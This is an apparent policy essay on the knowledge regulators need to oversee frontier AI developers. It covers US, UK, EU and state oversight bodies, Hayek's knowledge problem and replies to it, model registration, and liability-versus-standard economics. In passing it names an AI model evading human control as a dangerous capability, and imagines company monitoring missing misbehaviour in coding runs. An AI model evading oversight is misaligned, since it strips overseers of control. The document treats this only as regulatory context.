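# What Regulators Need to Know to Oversee Frontier AI Development

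## The decisions a regulator makes and the knowledge each one needs

Frontier AI development is the research and large-scale training that produces the most capable general-purpose AI models. A small number of private companies do most of it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and people can then adapt it to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows what a model can do.

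In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) distinguishes the use of AI, which governments already regulate in fields such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, from the training of new models, which raises its own problems. One is that the builders do not fully understand what they have built. A lending regulator can examine the loans, but a regulator of development has to examine work inside a company. Sometimes that work involves a model no outsider has tried, because developers also use their models internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, a practice called internal deployment.

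### Who oversees frontier AI now

Two of the main bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, depend on the companies' consent. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses a newer name for it and lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks among the center's tasks. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major US frontier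 developer now takes part. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody at those companies or in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI. The UK institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has no direct regulatory powers either.

A presidential order of June 2026 widened the voluntary American arrangement. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before those models go to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Officials finalised the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

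California and New York can compel companies to hand over certain documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, sets up a channel for reporting incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and carries civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. The bill digest that CalMatters reproduces says developers must also send that office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights that office's power to make rules, which may include further reporting requirements.

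The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of the five bodies and is the only one that can oblige a developer to open a model to outside testing. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that this access can extend to source code. The office plans to begin with technical dialogues with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its first choice.

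### Local and system-level knowledge

All of these bodies use a mixture of two kinds of knowledge. Local knowledge is about one company's models, code, people and practices, and the people who work there hold most of it. System-level knowledge is about the whole industry rather than any single AI system. It covers how companies compare, how fast the field is moving, how the companies' actions interact, and how they affect third parties. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls this global knowledge, and argues in *Local and Global Knowledge in the Administrative State* (2015) that a trade-off between the two kinds recurs in long-standing disputes about how much a government should regulate and how it should organise its agencies.

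An engineer at one developer may know that the company's monitoring software missed a certain kind of misbehaviour in last month's coding runs, and exactly why, but probably doesn't know whether three rival companies saw the same thing. An official who receives incident reports from all four companies can see the pattern while understanding very little about their software.

### Five decisions

A regulator of frontier development has to decide whom to cover, what standard to set, whether a company complies, whether a model may be used or released, and when to intervene. The table matches each decision with the knowledge it needs.

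| Decision | Local knowledge needed | System-level knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to cover | How much computing a developer used in training, its revenue, what its best model can do | Which developers are at the frontier, and whether size still goes with danger |
| What standard to set | Which safeguards work on a given company's models, and what they cost it | The best practice found anywhere in the industry, and harms that fall on outsiders |
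| Whether a company complies | What staff did, set against what the company wrote that they would do | How other companies meet the same duty, so that an unusual case stands out |
| Whether a model may be used or released | The model's capabilities and safeguards, and its uses inside the company | What rival models already make possible, and how well prepared the likely victims are |
| When to intervene | What went wrong, and whether the company has contained it | Whether incidents at several companies share a cause, and what delay would cost |

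Two American approaches to coverage use different tests, so they require officials to know different things. New York's act counts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and puts its heavier duties on developers that also have large revenues. The company has both figures on file. Under the June presidential order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to cover using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so a model must be tested before anyone knows whether the framework applies to it. Anderljung and colleagues accepted training compute as an initial way to identify frontier models, but noted that better data or new algorithms can also produce a leading model. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

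A regulator may also fail to notice that a developer exists. Koonin observes that a training run on rented computers looks like weather forecasting from the outside. The EU deals with this by requiring developers to notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Commission's decision about which developers the rules cover depends on what companies tell it.

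The American states have left much of the drafting of standards to the companies. A large developer in New York will write its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability potentially catastrophic, and must describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry consensus. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California, which has a similar law, trusts companies to design their safety practices because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and gives public bodies the job of verifying the results. An official who has every framework can see which company has set its thresholds unusually high, while each company can compare its own framework only with what its rivals have published.

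To verify that a developer is complying with its own framework, a regulator needs information from inside the company. New York's attorney general may seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. A framework might commit the company to reviewing its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. To show that the company broke that commitment, the state would need facts that the published framework doesn't contain, including what the review consisted of and whether staff finished it in time.

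The US government already makes decisions about release, although no US law sets up a licensing system. During 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the testing apparently had little influence on the outcome. A regulator also has options between approving and blocking a release. Anderljung and colleagues expected that the right answer would often be release with added safeguards. Under the June order, officials and developers jointly pick partners for early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. They need system-level knowledge to pick those partners well, since the developer may not know which hospitals or utilities run the vulnerable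 software.

Regulators also have to decide when to act. Singer and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench a bad policy and waiting may leave the public exposed. Incident reports are supposed to help. In New York, a developer will have to file one within 72 hours of deciding that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to have reasonable grounds for believing so. When the state finds out therefore depends on the company's judgement of its own models. The EU AI Office can proceed in stages, opening a structured dialogue with a developer before it demands any measures. Christoph notes that the Commission can make the developer's promises in that dialogue legally binding.

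### Three parts of what a regulator lacks

An information asymmetry exists when the regulated company knows something relevant that the regulator does not. This explains only some of a regulator's ignorance, because the company doesn't know the answers to some questions either. A regulator lacks three kinds of knowledge: what the company knows and could tell it, what the company's people know only tacitly, and what nobody knows yet. One example that shows the difference is the question of whether a model that a developer uses only in-house could break into a well-defended computer network.

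A developer that has the test scores may prefer not to share them with the regulator. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays within individual firms along the AI supply chain. The remedy is a duty to report, with a penalty for lying, and New York's act contains both. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the two sides agree on another schedule. They face penalties for materially false statements about such risk unless they made the statements reasonably and in good faith. The state must protect the summaries and may keep them out of public records, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. But the reporting duty cannot provide results from tests that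 nobody has run.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder cannot fully write down. The people who ran the break-in test, for example, may have a feel for whether a failed attempt reflects a real limit of the model or only clumsy instructions or too few tries. A written report to the regulator would leave out most of what they rely on to judge this. To gain such knowledge, the regulator can hire people who have done the work, run its own tests on the model, or place its staff alongside the company's. CAISI hired Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI and now heads AI safety at the center. The EU AI Office can appoint outside experts from its Scientific Panel to evaluate a model.

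Skilled outsiders do find vulnerabilities. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. The difference is weak evidence about the testers' skill, because the UK institute also has far more money and staff.

The developer knows no more than the regulator about the rest of the question, which is whether a model that failed to break in would succeed with better software around it, or a year from now with a technique that nobody has invented yet. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that new methods can raise a model's capabilities after its release. Research and continued testing might settle the question, but stricter reporting duties or a regulator stationed in the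 company's offices would not, because there is no answer yet to report or observe. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information turns up. Koonin recommends public funding for interpretability research, which tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. He argues that markets underfund findings that benefit everyone.

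Rules can require things that current methods can't reliably do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites proposals that would require every AI system to explain its predictions, although such explanations are hard to produce for the most advanced systems with existing methods.

Sometimes knowledge is missing only because different companies each hold part of it. In the supply chain that Reed and colleagues describe, the developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and the customers, who know how they use it, may never hear about the failures. Some risks come from interactions between several suppliers' products and appear only in use. In such cases, a regulator can produce new knowledge through a horizontal review, which examines one question across several firms at once. It would need powers over other companies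 as well as the model's developer to do this.

All of these remedies depend on regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, computing power and legal powers a regulator needs to get and use knowledge. Guha and colleagues use a related term, institutional feasibility, for the executive branch's ability to develop a rule and carry it out effectively. They distinguish it from technical feasibility, which depends on whether engineers have an agreed method for doing what the rule requires. More staff can improve institutional feasibility but may not improve technical feasibility. An agency can also be strong in one kind of capacity and weak in another. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but it has no authority over developers. The EU AI Office has that authority, but Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models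 as small, and the supply of independent evaluators qualified to help it as even smaller.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator puts the interests of the firms it regulates above those of the public. Unlike an uninformed regulator, which might approve a dangerous model because its staff misread the test results, a captured one could read them correctly and approve the model anyway. Some ways of reducing ignorance can make capture more likely. A regulator that recruits from the developers, or sends its officials to work alongside them, gains tacit knowledge that no filing would contain, but it also ends up with staff who have friends, and perhaps future employers, at the companies they are judging.

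## Whether a central authority can know enough: Hayek's argument and the replies

Regulators can gain knowledge through reporting duties, expert staff and officials posted inside companies. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central body can collect much of the knowledge an economy depends on, however honest and able its officials are. Several opponents of AI regulation now base their case on his argument.

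### Hayek's argument

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning, which it defines as the direction of a whole economy under one unified plan. If a single mind had full information about people's preferences and the means available to satisfy them, finding the best use of those means would be a problem of pure logic. But nobody has that information. It is scattered among different people in pieces that are often incomplete and contradictory. In Hayek's view, the case for central planning therefore depends on whether it is easier to bring all the pieces to one authority or to give each person the extra information they need to fit their plans with everyone else's.

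For Hayek, whether a central authority can know enough depends on the kind of knowledge. He conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, although somebody still has to choose the experts. He thought this was only a small part of the problem. An economy also needs knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle, a worker whose skill could be better used, or a surplus stock to draw on when deliveries stop. A shipper who fills half-empty cargo steamers makes a living from such facts. Nearly everyone knows some of them, and society benefits only if it leaves the decision to the person who knows or gets his active cooperation.

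Statistics can't convey this knowledge. To compile a statistic, an official has to count different things as the same, ignoring differences in location and quality that may matter to a particular decision. The facts also keep changing. Hayek observed that economic totals look stable partly because managers make small daily adjustments that the totals don't show. A planner who works from statistics must therefore find some way to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

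Most of Hayek's examples are not tacit knowledge in the strict sense. The shipper could tell an official that a steamer has room in its hold, but the ship might have sailed before a ministry acted on the news. Later writers in his tradition put more weight on know-how that people can't articulate. The law professor Gregory Dickinson goes further in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), arguing that some knowledge doesn't exist until a person has to choose. His example is buying fire insurance for a house he had recently bought. Until he settled on an amount, neither he nor anyone else knew how much was right for him.

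Hayek wrote that the man on the spot cannot decide on the facts of his immediate surroundings alone, because he also has to fit his decisions into changes across the whole economy. Hayek's answer was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people who use tin economise on it without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although only a handful of people know the cause. Hayek admitted that the adjustment is never perfect and that it works less well when prices are rigid.

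Prices have another advantage. *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge*, a commentary on Hayek, points out that a trader who misstates what a good is worth to him deceives only himself. But a company reporting to a regulator may gain by misstating the facts, a situation economists have modelled formally.

### Vermeule's replies

Vermeule accepts that local knowledge is valuable and that much of it is hard to pass on, but he denies that this settles the matter in favour of markets. A person who knows one business intimately may have no idea how his actions affect others, and Vermeule stresses that this short-sightedness does harm even when people aren't selfish. Prices correct only some of it. They don't help when several arrangements would work equally well and everyone needs to pick the same one, as when manufacturers choose a common technical standard. An agency or a standards committee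 can choose one and publish it, often without compelling anyone. Frontier developers have a similar problem with incident reports, which are hard to compare unless every company means the same thing by a serious incident.

Prices can also mislead. A monopolist charges more for a product than it costs to make one more unit, so buyers economise on the product more than its scarcity warrants. Hayek accepted regulation to curb monopoly, and Vermeule replies that the same reasoning would allow regulation in every other case where a price differs from the real cost. Pollution is the usual example, because a factory's prices leave out the damage its smoke does to the neighbours.

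Markets also give people too little incentive to gather information. A trader who pays for research profits by acting on it, but his trades move the price, and competitors who spent nothing can infer from it what he learned. The better prices convey information, as Hayek described, the less profitable the research becomes. Vermeule concludes that no market can use information with full efficiency as long as information is costly. The problem is more direct in safety research, where a developer that pays for months of testing and publishes the results gives them to its rivals for free.

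Vermeule takes another point from the philosopher Karl Popper, who favoured limited experiments in policy. Officials who don't know how an industry will respond to a rule can learn by trying one. Deep ignorance may therefore be a reason to intervene cautiously, since officials who do nothing learn less. Interventions also have drawbacks that nobody foresaw, so Vermeule would judge each one on its merits, with no general presumption for or against intervening.

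Vermeule's last reply is that agencies can gather local knowledge themselves. Under American law they generally invite public comments on proposed rules. Some negotiate rules directly with companies, unions and public-interest groups. The federal commission on childhood vaccines includes health experts, lawyers and two parents whose children suffered a vaccine-related injury or death. But companies with money and a great deal at stake may send most of the useful comments. Officials can then come to favour an industry without a corrupt motive, because the information they receive is slanted. Vermeule calls this epistemic capture. It is an obvious danger in frontier AI, where few people outside the companies can write a well-informed comment on a technical rule.

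In an earlier blog post, *The Hayek Fallacy*, Vermeule objected to Hayek's comparison between the many minds in a market and the single mind of a planner, pointing out that a modern legislature has hundreds of members and draws on thousands of staff. Steve Horwitz, defending Hayek in the comments, replied that adding more experts would not solve the problem, because Hayek believed that the knowledge experts can put into words is only a small part of what people need to coordinate.

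Vermeule's account of government itself gives Horwitz some support. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews major rules that federal agencies propose. Agency staff complain that its analysts don't understand the subjects they review, and Vermeule agrees that no number of meetings or new hires would give the office the knowledge an agency gains by doing the work. He still wants a central reviewer, because separate agencies overlook their effects on one another. More than a dozen federal agencies took part in the response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and decisions were slow and confused. AI oversight has already had the opposite problem, since CAISI's specialists seem to have had little influence on the government's decision about the Anthropic model they tested.

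*Expert knowledge and the administrative state* takes a position between Hayek's and Vermeule's. It accepts that good policy needs experts but holds that they are reliable only in the right institutions. It recommends competition and open disagreement among expert bodies, which would be a reason for CAISI and the UK institute to test the same models separately.

Vermeule's replies refute a blanket presumption against regulation, but they are theoretical and do not show whether any particular agency knows enough to do its job.

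### The argument against regulating AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), the American lawyer Jeffrey Depp argues that government can't regulate AI effectively. He says that neither federal nor state regulators have "the knowledge necessary to determine what AI should become", and that even if they did, politics would steadily turn limited oversight into extensive control. Depp doesn't call for a regulatory vacuum, but in a March 2026 essay, *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, he relies mainly on market discipline. He argues that companies that fail their customers on safety and reliability lose sales and reputation, and that they learn of these failures faster than any agency could tell them.

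Hayek's argument applies in full to an official who has to plan what AI should become, because choosing the best uses of AI for the next ten years would require knowing the wants and circumstances of millions of people. Limiting harm to outsiders takes much less knowledge. If a model helps amateurs make biological weapons, an official can forbid the company to release it without knowing which of its other uses will prove valuable.

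The two jobs do overlap, since a rule that blocks a release also blocks its benefits, and somebody has to weigh those benefits against the harm prevented. Dickinson asks whether a reduction in deceptive deepfake election adverts is worth the loss of political parody that people never make for fear of legal liability, and answers that no one knows. He also notes that researchers still disagree, after about a century of interest, on whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, and asks what hope there is of wise laws on generative AI. These are good objections to detailed rules about common, modest harms. They have less force against a precaution that imposes little burden and addresses a danger that could kill very many people, because an official can be badly wrong about the benefits and still be right to require it. The official still needs some grounds for thinking the danger is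 real and the precaution works.

Market discipline supplies those grounds for some risks. A business that buys a coding assistant soon finds out if it writes bad code, and can switch to another. But the business learns almost nothing about whether the model could help a stranger grow a pathogen, and would bear only a small part of the loss. Depp himself writes that the dangers of AI are often unknown until they emerge through use. Learning through use works well when mistakes are small and a company can correct them, but a catastrophe could come before anyone had learned enough to prevent it. Dickinson's preferred alternative, the general law of torts and contracts, has a similar weakness. Courts can demand a company's documents and examine its conduct closely, but a claim for damages normally follows the injury, and no company can pay more than it and its insurers have.

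No current market price seems to carry much information about catastrophic risk. The price of tin rises because people who need tin bid for it, but the people who might die in an epidemic that a model helped to start make no bids that affect the price of a chatbot subscription. A developer's share price should reflect the chance of a disaster that ruins the company, but shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the price would be the same whether that disaster cost ten times the company's value or a thousand times. Insurance premiums come closer to reflecting the full risk, since an insurer has a reason to investigate what it may have to pay for. But policies limit how much the insurer pays, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Heavier liability would make prices reflect more of the risk, but only up to what the company and its insurer could pay.

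Regulators may share this gap in the market's knowledge. In Notice & Comment's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee separate two problems in Hayek's work. The first is that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people, which public comments on a proposed rule can partly remedy. The second is that some of it doesn't exist yet, such as how companies will adapt to the rule and what technologies will appear. For frontier models, the second problem is harder. Officials know whom to ask, because a few companies hold most of the knowledge about how the models work, but those companies can't foresee everything either. The Civitas Institute compares language models to the complex systems in Hayek's Nobel lecture, whose general principles people can understand even when they can't predict particular outcomes. If the comparison is right,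 the developer isn't quite Hayek's "man on the spot", because it has no intimate knowledge of what its own model will do in a new situation.

Kiesling and Lee want agencies to act despite this, and to write rules they expect to revise. They recommend expiry dates, pilot programmes and reviews of how a rule has worked. They also value differences between states, because each state can learn from the others. California splits the work of building car-charging networks between utilities and private firms, Texas generally bars utilities from owning public chargers, and Florida let utilities build networks before changing course in 2024. Learning from state differences suits AI less well where a mistake could spread, since people in every state would face the consequences if one state's lax rules let a dangerous model out. But an expiry date on a testing requirement would add little burden and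 would force officials to check whether the test still measured anything useful.

Part of the Hayekian case concerns whose values AI should follow rather than how to limit harm. In *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 2026), Adam Thierer objects to new government powers over alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. He argues that alignment isn't an equation that experts can solve, and asks whose values they would impose. This is a serious objection to an agency that tries to choose a model's values, but it has little bearing on one that checks whether a model stays within limits its developer has announced. Thierer also fears that alignment will become a pretext for political control, and giving officials better information would not remove that concern.

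### Registration, and what officials lose by simplifying

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, starts from the same lack of knowledge in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) but draws the opposite conclusion, that government should first make itself able to see what the companies are building. Scientists who know the field best disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some of the people who could settle particular questions work under secrecy agreements inside the companies. Officials can buy a car and crash it, or read the patent on a machine, but a frontier model costs too much for academic researchers to reproduce. Outside testers can send it questions, but they can't see how often the public asks the same ones or whether the company altered the model after the test.

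She therefore wants a national register of the most advanced models, which she first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Before deploying such a model in the country, a developer would have to disclose, in confidence, the computing power and data used in training, the parameter count, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would face penalties for fraud or omissions, but it wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before they used it. If one company's disclosure revealed a danger that others had not tested for, officials could quickly stop deployment by suspending registrations. Officials would also see every company's disclosures, which would give them system-level knowledge that no single developer has.

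The EU's duty to notify the Commission about the most advanced models partly serves this purpose. Hadfield's register would require much more information. But deployment in the country would trigger the duty to register, so a developer that kept its best model for internal use might not have to register it.

Hadfield takes the idea behind the register from the political scientist James Scott, who used the word legibility for a state's ability to see and record what it governs. To collect taxes, early states mapped land into plots, attached a name to each, and in some cases made people take surnames. Official maps replaced local knowledge and overlapping uses of land. Hadfield sees this as the foundation for later courts, credit and regulation. But Scott's own book, *Seeing Like a State*, is largely a warning. He examines schemes to improve the human condition that failed, and blames much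 of the failure on planners who trusted their simplified picture over practical local know-how, which he called metis. A map that gives each field one owner leaves out the neighbours who graze animals on it after the harvest, and an official who has only the map may abolish their rights without knowing they existed.

Hayek's objection to statistics, that they treat unlike things as alike, also applies to a register of models. Two models might have the same training compute and parameter count, although one had careful safeguards and the other had almost none. An entry saying that a company tested for cyber capabilities would not show that the engineers disagreed about the result or had run out of time. These omissions would matter most if officials began to regulate by the register alone, for example by leaving every model below a size threshold unexamined. Hadfield allows for some of this,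 since she expects the threshold to move and accepts that smaller models may turn out to need regulation. She chose the frontier because government lacks information about the models there, and does not claim that danger starts at that point.

Registration does not settle who should turn a general aim into technical requirements. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets for this. Government would set an outcome, for instance that a model must not raise the risk of a terrorist group developing a biological weapon above the level that existing tools already create. Licensed private firms would compete to devise tests and requirements that achieve it, and each developer would choose one of these firms as its regulator. The scheme borrows Hayek's idea that competition helps discover methods, but government would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Officials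 would also have to judge whether a firm's methods worked, and Hadfield herself says that there is no established science yet for measuring these risks. Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient licensed firm, so officials would need enough knowledge of their own to notice if a firm was too lenient.

### Whether AI could supply the missing knowledge

Hayek wrote before computers could store and search records of millions of transactions, and some writers think AI has weakened his argument. The economist Acemoglu (2023) suggested that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have changed the debate. In August 2026 the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu went further, arguing that AI could make a socialist economy possible, according to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). He thinks AI could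 predict what people want, what they can produce and at what cost better than prices summarise this information.

Valentin Boboc's *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?* objects to planning partly because of the computing power it would need. It cites an estimate that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion people would mean solving 480 trillion equations, which would take the leading supercomputers about 10.5 quintillion years. This objection is weak, because a planner who accepted a rough answer could need far less computing. Boboc's better objection is that markets create the information a planner would need. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* points out that an AI system can learn about preferences and costs from recorded sales, but once it makes the allocations itself, those sales stop and it has nothing new to learn from. American electricity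 markets rely heavily on computing but still need people to supply information. A central program decides which power stations should run, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes, using the offers and bids that companies submit.

Thinking Machines, an AI developer, sides with Hayek. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026), a blogger who shares the view, the company argues that productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held, and that a centralised intelligence would have as much trouble collecting it as a central planner does. Economists make the same argument, but the company's statement is about its own strategy and so is not independent evidence.

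The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that AI can predict complex social outcomes either. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises a working paper in which he describes a contest among 160 research teams. They used machine learning and years of data to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents, and their models did only slightly better than chance. The contest predates today's models, so it is weak evidence of how well current AI would do. But Sunstein attributes the poor results to missing data, which a more powerful model would not supply by itself. He grants that AI may beat human forecasters and give useful ranges of probability, some of which will narrow as it improves.

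Most of this dispute concerns planning a whole economy, and a regulator of AI developers needs to know much less. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests, more modestly, that AI might help regulators predict whether a rule will work and find existing rules that need changing. But such predictions require knowledge that Kiesling and Lee say doesn't exist yet. For example, a forecast of how developers will respond to a new testing rule has to allow for strategies that the developers haven't thought of.

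AI could help more with reading. Hayek assumed that a central authority would have to work from statistics because it couldn't take in the detail. An agency with good AI tools could ask for complete test logs, every version of a safety assessment, and thousands of incident reports in the engineers' own words, then search them for patterns that no summary table would show. AI might also make this detail easier for companies to supply. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue on a Lawfare podcast that AI could greatly reduce the cost of complying with AI regulation, and propose that some new rules take effect only once cheap compliance tools exist.

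Tools like these would weaken Hayek's point about statistics but not his others. They can't recover what an engineer noticed but never wrote down. The agency would also probably have to rely on a model made by one of the companies it oversees, which would be awkward when the logs concerned that company. However fast the software processed the records, the agency would still depend on the developer to hand over complete and honest ones.

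## Economic models of regulating a better-informed firm

A company that knows more than its regulator can profit from the difference. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled how much this costs the public under different kinds of rule. The models are heavily simplified, but they show exactly what a regulator must know to use each kind of rule well, which the dispute over Hayek left vague.

### Liability after harm or rules set beforehand

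*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways of making firms careful. A regulator can set a safety standard that firms must meet before they operate, or courts can make firms pay for harm after it happens. In the model, a firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Each firm knows its own h, while the regulator knows only how h varies across firms.

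The regulator can't tell the firms apart, so it has to set one standard for all of them, and the best one requires the care that would suit an average firm. Relatively harmless firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm weighs the harm it could cause, so the more dangerous ones take more care without any official needing to know how dangerous they are. If victims always sued and firms could always pay, every firm would choose the right level of care, and a standard would add nothing.

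But because firms have limited assets and victims don't always sue, a firm behaves as if the harm were the smaller of h and its assets, multiplied by the chance of a suit. In Shavell's example, firms could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best uniform standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If each has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, liability works better than the standard. With $60,000 and a 50 percent chance, even the most dangerous firm acts as if it could do only $30,000 of harm, and the standard works better.

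Catastrophic AI risk fits both exceptions. Suppose a developer with assets of $500 billion could cause $5 trillion of harm, and its victims had an even chance of bringing a successful suit. The developer would take only as much care as a harm of $250 billion would warrant, a twentieth of the true figure. The chance of a suit could also be low. Shavell notes that victims of health and environmental harm often can't trace its source, or discover it only years later. If someone made a pathogen with advice from several chatbots and many published papers, investigators might never establish what each had contributed. Cyberattacks may be easier to trace if the developer keeps good logs, so liability may be more useful there.

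Liability's advantage also depends on the firm knowing the risk better than the regulator does. Shavell extends the model by splitting the harm into a part that depends on the firm's own circumstances, which only the firm knows, and a part common to all firms, which only the regulator knows. The two parts correspond closely to local and system-level knowledge. When the common danger is much greater than firms believe, liability fails because firms base their care on their own low estimate, and a standard does better. In AI, the common part might include how many hostile groups are trying to make a pathogen, which an intelligence agency is more likely to know than a developer. Shavell notes that the regulator may be unable to tell firms what it knows, because the information can be too complex or technical to convey. Secrecy is a further obstacle to sharing intelligence reports.

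Shavell favours combining a safety standard with liability for most risks. The standard sets a minimum, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it, so the standard can be lower than it would be alone. In his example, when firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of a suit, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $70. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance, it stays at $86.12, because liability no longer makes any firm do more than the standard requires. Catastrophic AI risk is closer to this second case, so a regulator that sets a lenient standard can't count on the courts to make up for it.

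*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) also compares the administrative costs of liability and regulation. Courts get involved only after an accident, while an agency must also check firms that would never have had one. This is a weak argument against regulating frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them to check.

Courts also make mistakes. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, and that it may be worth finding out beforehand how risky firms are and setting standards accordingly. In some situations, they would exempt a firm that met the standard from all liability. That would be a mistake when the regulator knows little, because the developer would lose its main financial reason to act on dangers that the standard had missed.

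### Prices or quantities

A regulator that acts beforehand can require a certain amount of safety, or it can set a price on safety and let each firm decide how much to supply. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that the two approaches have the same result if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. The results differ when the regulator is unsure, has to announce a single number, and can't change it for a while.

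Let q be the amount of safety, B(q) its benefit to the public and C(q) its cost to the firm. Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of safety. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because each further unit costs more than the last. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit does less good. The denominator is always positive, so a price is better than a fixed quantity when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when it is flatter.

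When the regulator sets a price, a firm whose costs turn out high supplies less safety than the regulator expected. That is the right response if marginal benefit is nearly flat, but if it is steep, the shortfall does serious damage because the missing units were worth far more than the price. With σ² = 4 and C″ = 2, a benefit slope of −1 gives Δ = 0.5, so the price is better, while a slope of −6 gives Δ = −2, so the quantity is better. If uncertainty about the general level of benefits is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, it hurts both methods equally and drops out of the formula.

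Weitzman's examples of steep benefits include the point at which pollution makes a river unfit for swimming, and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. Protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model, looks like the defence example. Security that falls just short of stopping a determined thief may be worth very little, which favours a fixed requirement. Reducing ordinary errors in a medical chatbot is different, because preventing each error probably does about as much good as preventing the one before.

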